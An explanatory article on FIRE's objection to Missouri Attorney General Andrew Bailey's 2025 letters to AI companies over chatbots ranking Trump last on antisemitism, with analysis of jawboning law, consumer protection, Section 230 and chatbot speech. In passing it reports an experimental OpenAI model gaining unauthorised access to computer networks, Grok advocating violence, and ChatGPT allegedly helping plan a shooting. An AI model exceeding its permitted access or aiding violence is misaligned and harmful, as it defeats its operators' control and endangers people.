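# FIRE's criticism of Missouri Attorney General Andrew Bailey's inquiry into AI chatbots

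## The antisemitism ranking and Missouri's letters to four AI companies

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about the political content of their AI chatbots. A conservative media group had asked six chatbots to rank recent US presidents on antisemitism, and three had put Donald Trump last. Bailey suggested that such answers might break Missouri's consumer-protection law, and he asked the companies for internal records. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) objected. Its essay *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*, written after Bailey had left office, argued that he had used a law against fraud to pressure companies over protected speech.

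FIRE is a nonpartisan US organisation that campaigns and litigates for free speech. It began in 1999 by defending speech on university campuses and expanded in 2022 to defend free expression in general.

Bailey, a Republican and former army officer, was appointed attorney general in January 2023 and won election in 2024. As the state's chief lawyer, he was responsible for enforcing its consumer laws. ProPublica reported that he often used the office for fights over diversity programmes, gender and abortion. A Republican state legislator told its reporters that Bailey was keeping his campaign promises.

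### The test of 23 June

The ranking came from MRC Free Speech America, an arm of the conservative Media Research Center. On 23 June 2025 its researchers gave six chatbots the same instruction: "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically in regards to antisemitism." They also asked each chatbot how recent its training data was.

| Chatbot | Company | Trump's place | Training data up to, by the chatbot's own account | Web search |
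|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Google | Last | January 2025 | Google Search |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Last | October 2023 | Bing |
| Meta AI | Meta | Last | August 2024 | Bing |
| Copilot | Microsoft | No ranking given | April 2023 | Bing |
| Grok | xAI | First | February 2025 | None reported |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | First | July 2024 | Available, not used |

The three answers gave different reasons for ranking Trump low. Gemini's listed statements by Trump that critics saw as playing down white supremacist antisemitism, and ChatGPT's made a similar point about far-right violence. Meta AI's answer faulted him for overreach because he had threatened Harvard's tax-exempt status over allegations of antisemitism. It ranked Joe Biden first while acknowledging that the search results held no direct information on Biden's stance. Meta AI's answer was poor, and MRC had reason to complain about it.

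MRC's most specific factual complaint concerned Trump's 2017 remark that there were "very fine people on both sides" of a protest in Charlottesville, Virginia, where white supremacists had marched. Trump went on to say that he did not mean the neo-Nazis and that people should condemn them totally. MRC calls the usual account a hoax because it leaves this out. Four of the chatbots mentioned the remark, but two of them, Grok and DeepSeek, ranked Trump first, so mentioning it did not by itself determine his rank.

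One published answer per chatbot proves that the system can produce that answer, but does not show how often it does. A chatbot draws each next word from a set of probabilities, so the same question can produce a different ranking on a second try. To find a political slant, researchers would have to repeat the question many times, reword it, ask about other politicians and subjects, and check whether the chatbot applies the same standard to everyone. MRC did not report doing any of this. The six systems also did not all work from the same information, as the table shows, and chatbots are an unreliable source on their own training dates.

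The question also doesn't specify what the ranking should measure, which could be a president's own remarks, his policy towards Israel, his handling of universities, or the number of antisemitic incidents during his term. MRC used the number of incidents against Biden, citing the Anti-Defamation League's count of 2,026 in 2020 and 9,354 in 2024. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA), a news service, put the question to ChatGPT and got different reasons. According to JTA's *Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*, ChatGPT cited Trump's dinner with the antisemite Nick Fuentes, his use of the slur "shylock" about bankers, and his charge that Jews who vote for Democrats are disloyal. Trump's rank depends on whether one gives more weight to these episodes or to the Jerusalem embassy.

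Bias in the training text, or in the later tuning that shapes how a chatbot responds, could still well have produced three last places out of five rankings. But the test provides no way to distinguish bias from chance, search results or a reasonable choice of criteria, and it is even weaker evidence of whether anyone at the companies intended the result.

### What the letters asked for

Bailey's office sent its letters on 9 July. The letter to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, is on Bailey's letterhead, and his acting chief of staff, James Lawson, signed it. The Missouri Attorney General (2025) treated the ranking as an error of fact, on the grounds that Trump had moved the US embassy to Jerusalem, signed the Abraham Accords (agreements between Israel and several Arab states), has Jewish relatives, and had supported Israel militarily and economically. The office did not address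 the remarks on which Gemini and ChatGPT had based their rankings. It also left out MRC's point about Charlottesville, the claim in the dispute that came closest to being checkable.

The office then tied the ranking to an older grievance. Missouri had sued the Biden administration for pressing social media companies to remove posts, in the case that became *Murthy v. Missouri*, and the letter presented chatbots as "Factcheck 2.0", successors to the fact-checkers whom those companies had employed. It closed by asking for Microsoft's "voluntary compliance" with two questions and two demands for documents:

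1. Has the company ever had a policy or practice of designing its algorithms to disfavour people for their political affiliation or positions, including by selecting inputs for reasons other than accuracy?
2. Has it ever had reason to believe that its algorithms do this in practice?
3. Provide all documents on using the AI system to ban, down-rank, suppress or otherwise obscure any input so as to produce "a deliberately curated response".
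4. Provide all documents and communications on the rationale, training data, weighting or design behind Trump's unfavourable ranking, including any decision to treat him differently from other politicians.

The Verge's *A Republican state attorney general is formally investigating why AI chatbots don’t* pointed out that the wording of the third request could cover virtually every document about training a language model. Developers select and filter text at every stage of building one.

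Still, nothing in the letter compelled Microsoft to answer. Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Issues A Demand Letter To Google And Meta* (2025) explains that, twelve days earlier, Bailey had served those two companies with a civil investigative demand over their treatment of firearms content. Such a demand, under section 407.040 of the Missouri statutes, obliges a company to hand over documents. The Microsoft letter invoked no such power and named no penalty for silence. The office took a harder tone in public. Its press release from the same day as the Microsoft letter, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, described "a formal demand letter" and a fight against censorship "targeted at our President".

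The four letters shared most of their wording. The law firm Kelley Drye's *State AGs, and Mark Twain, Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use* summarised them as a group with the same four requests. FIRE describes the OpenAI letter as relying on the same points about the embassy, the accords and family ties. The Google letter differed more. According to Evotek's *Missouri AG Probes Google AI for Alleged Political Bias*, it named Gemini where Microsoft's named Copilot, and it added a complaint about "barely concealed leftist rhetoric" in answers on America's founding fathers. The Microsoft letter lacks this complaint, but its fourth request also covers "narratives about the founding fathers". The office seems to have worked from a template without fully adapting it.

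### The consumer-protection argument

Bailey relied on the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act (MMPA), the state's general law against deception, false advertising and other unfair practices in commerce, which also covers sellers who conceal a material fact. In its strongest form, his argument is that a company deceives customers if it promotes its chatbot as a source of neutral, factual answers while privately tuning it to disfavour one political side. Customers can't find this out, because only the company can see how it trained the system. The argument has little to do with whether Trump deserved a better place in the ranking. On this view, the state is policing the company's advertising rather than the chatbot's opinions, and a company that openly sold a left-leaning chatbot would have deceived nobody. *‘Show us the code’* (2025), a sympathetic commentary on the conservative site American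 Thinker, described the worry as one about hidden gatekeepers whose code outsiders can't audit.

Both Republican and Democratic states apply consumer law to AI. Kelley Drye reported that the day after Bailey's letters, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, under consumer-protection and fair-lending laws, partly over AI models that the state believed disadvantaged minority borrowers. Before Bailey's inquiry, the Montana Attorney General (2024) wrote to Google in February 2024 about Gemini's slant, citing Montana's consumer-protection and human rights statutes.

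The Microsoft letter contained little of what a deception claim needs. Such a claim starts from something the seller told the buyer, but the office quoted no advertisement, product page or terms of service. The statement that chatbots "simply ferret out facts from the vast worldwide web" is the office's own paraphrase of what companies want people to believe. The office's only evidence of slanting by design was the ranking. Massachusetts, by contrast, could point to a specific variable in Earnest's underwriting and to a rule that automatically refused applicants without at least a green card.

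The user also asked for a ranking from best to worst, which is a judgement. In *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, an article for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Brown (2025) argues that no judge would find an objective answer to such a question, because the answer depends on the values of whoever gives it. Brown accepts that chatbots make factual errors and pick up biases from their training text, but thinks it laughable that companies would deliberately train theirs against Trump and so damage products on which they are spending vast sums. This last claim is an inference about motive, and the first of Bailey's two questions was at least a fair way to test it.

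### Errors in the letters

The office's letter to Microsoft wrongly counts Copilot among three chatbots that "rated President Donald Trump dead last", and demands every document behind Copilot's supposed ranking. The MRC article cited in the letter's footnote reported that Copilot would not answer. The office's press release lists only ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini as having ranked Trump last, although it includes Copilot among the platforms with "deeply misleading answers".

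The choice of recipients is harder to attribute to carelessness. Bailey wrote to the makers of all four chatbots that had not ranked Trump first, but not to xAI or DeepSeek. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* noted the omission of xAI, whose Grok was then calling itself "MechaHitler" and advocating violence. The omission is also hard to reconcile with the consumer-protection argument. Under that argument, the direction of a slant should not matter, so ranking Trump first should be as much a reason as ranking him last to ask whether a company secretly tuned its chatbot.

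Reports differ on the deadline. JTA reported that the companies had until 23 July to explain themselves. In his letter to Microsoft, Bailey requested a reply at the company's "earliest convenience" and asked the company to get in touch if the reply would take more than 30 days, a period that would have ended on 8 August. American Thinker and Evotek also give 30 days.

### Section 230 and "neutral publishers"

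Besides invoking the MMPA, the office suggested that the maker of a slanted chatbot could lose the "safe harbor" that federal law gives to "neutral publishers". The safe harbor refers to Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else supplied. If a Facebook user defames a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Meta.

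That protection depends on who created the content, not on whether the service is neutral. A website with openly partisan owners is as protected from liability for its readers' comments as one with no politics, and a companion clause protects services that in good faith remove material they consider objectionable. The press release came closer to the law than the letter did, since it distinguished platforms that host other people's content from companies that create their own. It then added the qualification "falsely advertised as neutral fact", which, as Brown points out, makes no difference, because a company's liability for its own content depends on whether that content breaks some law.

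Whether Section 230 covers chatbot output is an open question. A chatbot composes new sentences, which looks like creating content, but it does so from patterns in text that other people wrote and in response to a user's prompt. The letter's theory fails either way. If the statute covers chatbot output, it covers slanted answers as well as balanced ones. If it does not, Microsoft had no immunity to lose, and Missouri would still have needed to find a law that the ranking violated. The false-advertising claim does not depend on this question, because a company's advertisements are its own words and Section 230 never protected them.

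### What followed in Missouri

None of the four companies is known to have answered the letters publicly, and it is unclear whether any replied privately to Bailey's office. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment or did not respond when Platformer asked. FIRE later noted that no lawsuit had followed.

Bailey left office too soon to take the matter much further. On 18 August 2025, ten days after the 30-day deadline passed, he announced that he would resign on 8 September to become co-deputy director of the FBI (Missouri Attorney General, 2025). He has since left that job, effective 2 October 2026 (Kroesen, 2026, *Andrew Bailey Announces his Return to Missouri*). It would not have been unusual for him to send a letter and then take no further action. ProPublica describes his office doing so with a suburban St. Louis school district after a fight between students. His earlier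 use of consumer law against Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, ended in a settlement after a federal judge blocked the investigation as probably retaliatory. Bailey then acknowledged that he had found no evidence of misconduct.

Bailey's successor, Catherine Hanaway, a former federal prosecutor and fellow Republican, promised "a different style" in an interview published by Audacy as *Catherine Hanaway takes over as Missouri attorney general vowing a ‘different style’*. She named Medicaid fraud, consumer protection and violent crime as her priorities and showed little interest in headline-grabbing lawsuits. The Missouri Attorney General (2025) published a long list of her office's work in its first 100 days, which included 17 civil investigative demands to makers and sellers of kratom and similar drugs, an MMPA rule on age checks for pornographic sites, and a general concern about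 AI systems that lack safeguards for children, but not the chatbot letters. No public record shows that Hanaway pursued the inquiry or formally closed it.

In August 2026 her office signed a letter to OpenAI on a different matter, an experimental model that had gained unauthorised access to several computer networks (Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states, 2026). Two months later eight states, not including Missouri, were suing OpenAI or preparing to. According to Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, four of them allege harm to children and breaches of their consumer fraud acts, and the other four allege misleading statements about ChatGPT's safety.

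## FIRE's case that the letters were unlawful pressure on speech

FIRE's essay on the Missouri letters is undated, but FIRE calls Bailey the "now former" attorney general in it, so the essay appeared after 8 September 2025, at least two months after the letters went out. FIRE does not seem to have commented on the letters in July, but another free-speech group did. The week after the letters, Kazaryan and Haek of The Future of Free Speech accused Bailey of the same informal pressure for which Missouri had sued the Biden administration.

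The essay deals only with the letter to OpenAI. FIRE assumes that a chatbot's output is protected speech, a question courts have yet to settle. If it is, the ranking of presidents is political speech, and Bailey's claim that it was "objectively" wrong is one side of a political disagreement. FIRE argues that Bailey turned an opinion into grounds for a fraud investigation by calling the ranking "consumer misrepresentation". It accepts that consumer law has proper uses, such as against faulty toasters and false advertising. It also thinks the harm extends well beyond OpenAI, because every developer could conclude from the letter that one politically sensitive answer may bring an investigation. Engineers would then have a reason to reshape their models whenever political power changed hands.

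FIRE describes the OpenAI letter as "threatening to investigate the company". The Microsoft letter uses most of the same wording and contains no explicit threat to investigate. FIRE's case therefore depends on how courts treat officials' implied threats.

### Bantam Books and Vullo

American officials may criticise speech as harshly as they like, but they may not use their official power to suppress it. Will Creeley, FIRE's legal director, told a Senate committee in *Testimony of Will Creeley* (2025) that officials of both parties break this rule by "jawboning", which he defined as abusing their actual or perceived power to make others censor speech.

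The rule against such pressure comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to "encourage morality in youth", with no power to ban books or prosecute anyone. The commission wrote to distributors on official stationery, listed titles it considered unfit for under-18s, including the novel *Peyton Place*, and asked for their "cooperation". It usually added that it had a duty to recommend prosecutions for obscenity and that the police had the list too. Max Silverstein & Sons, the wholesaler for most of the state, received at least 35 of these notices. It stopped filling orders for the listed books and collected unsold copies from shops. A police officer usually visited to ask what it had done.

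The state argued that the commission only gave advice. The justices agreed that Silverstein would have broken no law by ignoring the notices, but they ruled against the state because he had reasonably read them as threats of prosecution, so his compliance "was not voluntary". Four publishers won the case even though the commission had written only to distributors.

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the rule in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York, had found that insurance policies sold with the NRA's endorsement broke state law. According to the NRA, she then privately told Lloyd's of London executives that she would be lenient about unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She later sent companies guidance letters that "encouraged" them to review their ties to the NRA. The Court held unanimously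 that the NRA had a plausible First Amendment claim. A plaintiff must allege conduct that, in context, a person could reasonably understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech.

The Court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could go ahead, so it took the NRA's allegations as true. Creeley went further than the justices when he told senators that New York's pressure had been "successful — and unlawful". When the case came back, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2025) again gave Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless the law they broke was clearly established.

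### The letter under the four factors

In its first *Vullo* ruling, the Second Circuit used four factors to distinguish threats from persuasion: tone, regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. According to Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn’t Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship*, the Supreme Court wrote approvingly of this framework but reversed the result. FIRE had also endorsed the framework.

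The requests in the Microsoft letter are mildly worded. The Missouri Attorney General's Office (2025) asked for "voluntary compliance" and a reply at Microsoft's "earliest convenience". Elsewhere it accused Big Tech of a "compulsive need to become an oracle" and said any reasonable observer would find the chatbot's results "openly biased". Polite wording alone doesn't protect an official, since the Rhode Island commission lost even though it thanked Silverstein in advance for his cooperation. But the commission also mentioned prosecution, and Vullo allegedly offered an explicit bargain in private. There is no public evidence of a similar conversation between Bailey's office and the companies.

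FIRE's case is strongest on Bailey's enforcement authority. His office told Microsoft that the company's activities "fall squarely within my authority" under the MMPA, which the attorney general enforces himself, whereas the Rhode Island commission could only recommend that someone else prosecute. Google and Meta also had reason to take Bailey seriously because he had served them with compulsory demands over firearms content less than two weeks earlier.

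The Second Circuit considered the mention of adverse consequences perhaps the most important factor, and the evidence on it is mixed. Bailey's office mentioned no fine or lawsuit. It did tell Microsoft that its representations to consumers might be inaccurate, cite the law against such inaccuracy, and suggest that the company could lose its federal "safe harbor" over slanted answers. That last threat was weak because no attorney general can remove Section 230 protection on his own. However, FIRE had counted talk of repealing Section 230 among the White House's threats in Missouri's case against the Biden administration. Bailey was blunter in his press release, where he said that deceptive chatbots "may very well violate Missouri law" and that "we will not allow AI to become just another tool for manipulation".

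None of the companies has said how it perceived the letter. Silverstein and Lloyd's both gave the officials what they wanted, which helped to show that they had felt threatened. The silence of OpenAI and Microsoft does not defeat FIRE's argument, because the test depends on what a reasonable recipient would understand.

A threat must also aim to punish or suppress speech, and this is where the letter differs most from the precedents. The commission wanted books off the shelves, and Vullo wanted Lloyd's to drop the NRA. Bailey's office never asked Microsoft to move Trump up the ranking. It asked for explanations and documents, which a state may legitimately seek before deciding whether anyone has broken the law. The press release is better evidence of an aim to suppress, because Bailey promised in it to "aggressively push back against this new wave of censorship targeted at our President".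 His choice of recipients fits that aim, since he didn't write to any company whose chatbot had ranked Trump first. Selective enforcement also counted against Vullo, who had allegedly offered to ignore insurers that wrote similar policies for customers other than the NRA.

A company that sued on FIRE's theory would probably have survived a motion to dismiss, the stage at which the Court decided *Vullo*, more because of the press release than the letter. To win, it would have needed stronger evidence of what Bailey's office wanted the companies to do.

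### Whether the pressure had to work

FIRE says the threat "no doubt put considerable pressure" on OpenAI to revise its outputs. FIRE cites no changed answer, company statement or internal message as evidence. Even a more favorable ranking from ChatGPT would prove little, because OpenAI often replaces its models and their answers vary anyway. FIRE's inference is reasonable, but "no doubt" is too strong.

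The law may not require such evidence. In *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026), Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago Law School argues that *Vullo* categorically bars officials from intentionally using threats or promised benefits to get around the First Amendment, however small the threat and whether or not it works. FIRE made a similar argument in a 2024 brief, quoting an appeals court's view that a threat can be unlawful even if the victim ignores it and the official gives up.

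Lakier writes that before *Vullo*, many judges instead asked how much force the official had applied, and the Ninth Circuit looked for threats so serious that they "overwhelm the private party". Bailey's letter would probably be lawful under that test because it requested voluntary answers. Under Lakier's rule, the case would depend on Bailey's intent, and the press release weakens his position on that point. Lakier thinks *Vullo* rejected the older approach, but she concedes that lower courts may miss this because the justices focused on the facts of the case and did not explicitly reject the earlier rulings. She also accepts that some government pressure is good for democracy, since it can make powerful media and technology companies respond to public concerns.

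Lakier applied the same reasoning to the letters when they came out, telling Platformer that Bailey's power to enforce consumer law did not entitle him to threaten an investigation to change how companies' products ranked Trump or spoke about him. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School called the fraud theory "performatively ridiculous". Both scholars thought the companies would have a strong legal position if they resisted, though neither was assessing a full court record.

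Douek doubted that the companies would resist. She said that winning in court is often not the point of such letters, because an official can use any embarrassing emails he obtains to shame a company into changing its policies. The companies may also find it easier to appease him than to fight. *Platformer* cited Meta's decision to stop fact-checking political speech after politicians complained. This shows that a company may give in to political pressure, but not that anyone altered a chatbot for Bailey.

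### Missouri's own jawboning case

FIRE finds it ironic that the letters came from Bailey, whose state had brought the best-known recent lawsuit against jawboning. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users accused Biden administration officials of pressing platforms to remove posts on topics including COVID-19, vaccines and elections. A district judge ruled for them in 2023. The Fifth Circuit narrowed his order but agreed that officials at the White House and several agencies had probably violated the First Amendment.

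The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2024 without deciding whether officials had coerced anyone. It held six to three that the states and users lacked standing, the right to bring the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*. Standing requires a concrete injury that is traceable to the defendant and that a court can remedy, as the National Constitution Center explains. The users could not show a clear enough link between the officials' pressure and the removal of their posts. The plaintiffs also claimed an injury to their interest in reading other people's posts. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Murthy v. Missouri*, the majority found this theory "startlingly broad", and the states had not identified any speaker or topic they had been unable to follow.

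OpenAI would have found it easier to trace the pressure to Bailey because he wrote to it directly, but it would still have had to show an injury. A ChatGPT user who suspected that OpenAI had softened its answers to please Missouri would face much the same difficulty as the users in *Murthy*.

The Justice Department (2026) announced a settlement of *Missouri v. Biden* in March 2026. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* describes a court-enforceable agreement that bars the Surgeon General, a federal public health agency and a federal cybersecurity agency from coercing social media companies into removing content. The Encyclopedia calls the ban permanent, while *Particle News* reports that it lasts ten years. *Particle News* also reports that the agreement covers only the individual plaintiffs' accounts and the two states' official accounts, and that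 agencies may still call a post wrong if they make no threat. The settlement did not resolve the wider First Amendment question.

In its February 2024 brief, which Creeley later attached to his Senate testimony, FIRE sided with Missouri and urged the justices to uphold the ruling against the Biden administration. It also harshly criticized Bailey in the brief. The day after he celebrated his victory in the district court, FIRE wrote, he and six other attorneys general warned Target that its Pride merchandise might violate state obscenity laws. He then opened a fraud investigation into Media Matters over its criticism of X. FIRE summed up his approach as "Jawboning for me but not for thee!" but added that being a hypocrite "doesn't necessarily make a person wrong". FIRE's own record is consistent, as it had opposed the same tactic under a Democratic administration.

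Bailey presented the chatbot letters as a continuation of the earlier lawsuit, and his office had a theory that connected them. In separate cases about social media laws, Missouri had told the Supreme Court that states have a duty to protect free speech from "private abridgment". On that theory, a technology company that slants its answers is a kind of censor, and a state that steps in is defending speech. FIRE called this argument Orwellian because it treats government regulation as a form of freedom. The argument has also done badly in court, where the justices held in 2024 that laws regulating platforms' expressive choices must face First Amendment scrutiny.

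Publishing a threat does not make it lawful, though it makes the official easier to hold to account. Bailey could also point out that he published his letters, whereas much of the pressure in *Murthy* was private, but Vullo had issued a press release too. Bailey's inconsistency is evidence about his motives at most, and the letters would be equally lawful or unlawful if another attorney general had sent them.

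### The false-advertising objection

Bailey's best reply to FIRE is that he was policing false advertising, which the First Amendment does not protect. FIRE agrees that states may do this. In *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech* (2026), FIRE's legislative counsel, John Coleman, told Kentucky legislators that existing fraud and consumer-protection laws were the right starting point for addressing AI harms. He preferred them to new AI rules because they apply to every technology and are more likely to survive a constitutional challenge.

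Coleman's advice is compatible with FIRE's criticism of Bailey if one separates a company's claims about its product from what the product writes. Suppose a company advertises that it never instructs its chatbot to favour a political party. Investigators can check whether that is true by reading the company's instructions and training records. They can't check a ranking on antisemitism this way, because it is a judgement. Even a factual error in an answer would not by itself be false advertising, since the company did not make the statement to sell anything.

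It is less clear whether a company could be liable for advertising its chatbot as "neutral." Courts usually treat vague praise as puffery, meaning sales talk that no reasonable buyer takes as a factual promise. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), the Ninth Circuit rejected a federal false-advertising claim over YouTube's statements about its commitment to free expression, partly for this reason. A claim based on a bare promise of neutrality could fail for the same reason. A specific promise, such as one to test the chatbot for equal treatment of both parties and publish the results, would be much easier to enforce. The MMPA also covers concealment, so secretly instructing a chatbot to disparage one party's politicians might violate it even if the company never advertised neutrality.

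Even a sound consumer claim would not have settled the First Amendment question. Everyone in *Vullo* accepted that the NRA-endorsed insurance was illegal, but the justices held that this did not protect the regulator if she had used her powers to suppress advocacy. They also made clear that the NRA was not immune from regulation. Missouri could therefore have investigated AI advertising, provided it did not use the investigation to change political answers. A letter limited to advertising would have quoted the advertisement in question, asked how the company checked that it was true, and gone to xAI as well. The first two questions to Microsoft, about policies and known bias, came fairly close to this, but the fourth request, for the records behind Trump's unfavourable ranking, did not.

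### When an attorney general investigates speech

In its 2024 brief, FIRE cited *Google v. Hood* (2016) as an example of an attorney general using investigative demands against online speech. Jim Hood, the attorney general of Mississippi, had served Google with a broad subpoena. The Fifth Circuit wrote about the importance of free speech on the internet but ruled against Google. It lifted an order against Hood because the company faced no penalty for ignoring the subpoena until a state court enforced it.

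Media Matters had more success in court, where a federal judge temporarily blocked Bailey's investigation of the group. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld a similar order against Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas. The appeals court found in *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025) that Paxton was probably retaliating against the group for its reporting on X, and Media Matters had evidence that his investigation had made it hold back on further stories.

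Hood and Paxton had both issued formal demands, and Bailey's letter to Microsoft was weaker than either. Neither ruling binds federal courts in Missouri, but together they suggest that a company challenging Bailey would have had to show that his letter had already harmed it, for example by leading it to change how its chatbot answers political questions. A company that had quietly made such a change to avoid trouble would have had little reason to reveal it in court.

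## Whether a chatbot's answer is protected speech

FIRE's argument works only if the First Amendment covers the answer in which ChatGPT ranked Trump last. *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* restrict government pressure on speech, so they do not stop an attorney general from pressing a manufacturer to redesign a toaster. FIRE therefore has to show that someone's free-speech rights cover ChatGPT's answer.

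The possible holders of a free-speech right in a chatbot's answer are the company that built the model, the user who typed the question and the people who read the answer. ChatGPT itself can't hold such a right. In FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), written for a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, FIRE's lawyer Ari Cohn noted that FIRE knew of no case in which anyone had claimed rights for an AI system itself.

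### Developers, users and readers

A language model's answers tend to reproduce the range of views in its training text, which the developer chooses. The developer then rewards some sample answers over others and sets rules for subjects such as weapons and harassment. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, compares these choices to a newspaper editor's. His example is Google's image generator, which in 2024 produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People treated the pictures as Google's opinions, and Google changed the system. The episode supports Barthold's view that developers control what their models produce, but it also shows that they can fail to foresee it.

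FIRE treats a chatbot's output as a joint product because users steer it with their requests. This is persuasive when a candidate drafts a leaflet with ChatGPT, revises it and hands it out, because the leaflet is hers as much as if she had used a word processor. FIRE also cites *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal judge blocked a California law against deceptive AI-made election content. The plaintiff had made and posted a parody video, so the ruling helps people who publish with AI more than it helps the companies that supply it.

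Readers have a claim that doesn't depend on who the speaker is. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court relied on the addressee's rights when it struck down a law that made the post office hold back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court refused to let a city punish a bookseller for having an obscene book without proof that he knew what was in it. Booksellers facing that risk would stock fewer books, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. Barthold applies the same reasoning to AI companies, arguing that an official who frightens a company also restricts what its customers can read.

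People wrote everything at issue in those cases. Barthold, who has since joined the trade association NetChoice, responded to this point at a September 2026 panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026). He said that Aristotle has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to read him. The example shows that the right to read a work doesn't depend on its author having rights. But Aristotle meant something by what he wrote, so the example leaves open whether the work needs an author at all.

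### *Moody v. NetChoice* and decisions made by algorithms

The best precedent for developers is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. A majority of the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and ranks other people's posts. It relied on *Hurley* (1995), in which the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade in Boston won the right to exclude a gay and lesbian group. The justices sent the Florida and Texas cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. Barthold concedes that the passage on selecting and ranking posts was therefore not strictly necessary to the result.

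A developer that selects training text and rewards certain answers does something similar to a platform that ranks posts, but the analogy is imperfect. The posts already exist, and the platform's staff can read one before deciding what to do with it. A chatbot composes its answer after the user asks, and usually nobody at the company sees it before the user does.

The majority in *Moody* also declined to address feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave. Justice Amy Coney Barrett went further in a separate opinion. If a platform writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a particular position, she reasoned, the algorithm merely carries out a human choice, which the First Amendment protects. She was less sure about a platform that asks an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets a language model decide what counts. She asked whether a human has then made an expressive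 choice but did not answer, and no other justice joined her opinion. Barthold thinks several courts, including the Ninth Circuit in a 2025 case over California's law on social media feeds, have since treated her questions as conclusions.

Courts were still working out the consequences in 2026. In June, according to the Techdirt writers Masnick and Gellis, the Florida judge in *Moody* again reasoned that the First Amendment protects content moderation, but he denied both sides a judgment without trial. In August a federal judge in San Jose refused to block California's limits on personalised feeds for minors. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge regarded such feeds as a "mirror" of users' interests rather than speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) attacks the ruling for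 protecting a platform's decision to block a post but not its decision to recommend one.

The mirror reasoning fits the ranking poorly, because someone who asks a chatbot to rank presidents gives it no opinion to reflect. It would fit better if the chatbot had learned the user's politics from earlier conversations and tailored its ranking to match.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A federal court first faced the question directly in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to a chatbot imitating a *Game of Thrones* character. Her claims included negligence, defective design and deceptive trade practices. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. According to the National Constitution Center, the company argued that listeners have a right to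 receive speech "regardless of its source". It compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 are protected speech.

In May 2025, Conway ruled that the company could assert its users' rights, just as earlier courts had let a beer seller assert the rights of customers whom a law kept from buying. But she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had listed media that resembled chatbots without explaining why the resemblance made "words strung together" by a model expressive. Relying on Barrett's opinion, Conway thought the output looked more like the work of an AI tool left to make decisions on its own. She let the product-liability claims proceed so far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in it.

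FIRE asked Conway to let the company appeal at once, because early rulings on a new technology tend to set the pattern for later ones. FIRE also argued in its brief that defamation requires speech, so people could not sue for libel over a chatbot's false claims about them if its output were not speech. Two days before Conway ruled, a Georgia court decided the libel case *Walters v. OpenAI* in OpenAI's favour. *The Listener's First Amendment*, an article in a student law journal, observes that the Georgia court applied ordinary defamation law as though the output were a publisher's speech. This supports FIRE's argument, though a court can decide whether a sentence defames someone without deciding who has a constitutional right to produce it.

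Cohn said in FIRE's *So to Speak podcast transcript* that Conway rejected all the outside briefs on the appeal as unhelpful. No appeal took place, and the parties settled in January 2026. Conway's doubt therefore does not bind any other court. It also has little bearing on developers' rights, since the company had relied on its users' rights.

The question has continued to arise in other lawsuits. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports on a woman who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University, and who disputes OpenAI's First Amendment defence in federal court. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses conservative activist Robby Starbuck's libel suit against Google over statements its AI tools generated. Starbuck doesn't need a court to rule that AI output is unprotected, because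 libel is actionable anyway. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* explains that the same is true of incitement and true threats.

### Whether anyone meant to say it

Garcia argued that speech requires an intent to express something. Conway agreed with the company that courts normally use this test for conduct, such as burning a flag, but she still required the output to be expressive. Garcia's argument is serious when applied to the ranking. Nobody at OpenAI wrote that Trump came last or read it before MRC's researchers did, and perhaps nobody there believed it. OpenAI built a system that can argue either side of almost any question. Training makes some answers more likely, but that doesn't make OpenAI their author, just as a university doesn't become the author of its graduates' essays by shaping their opinions.

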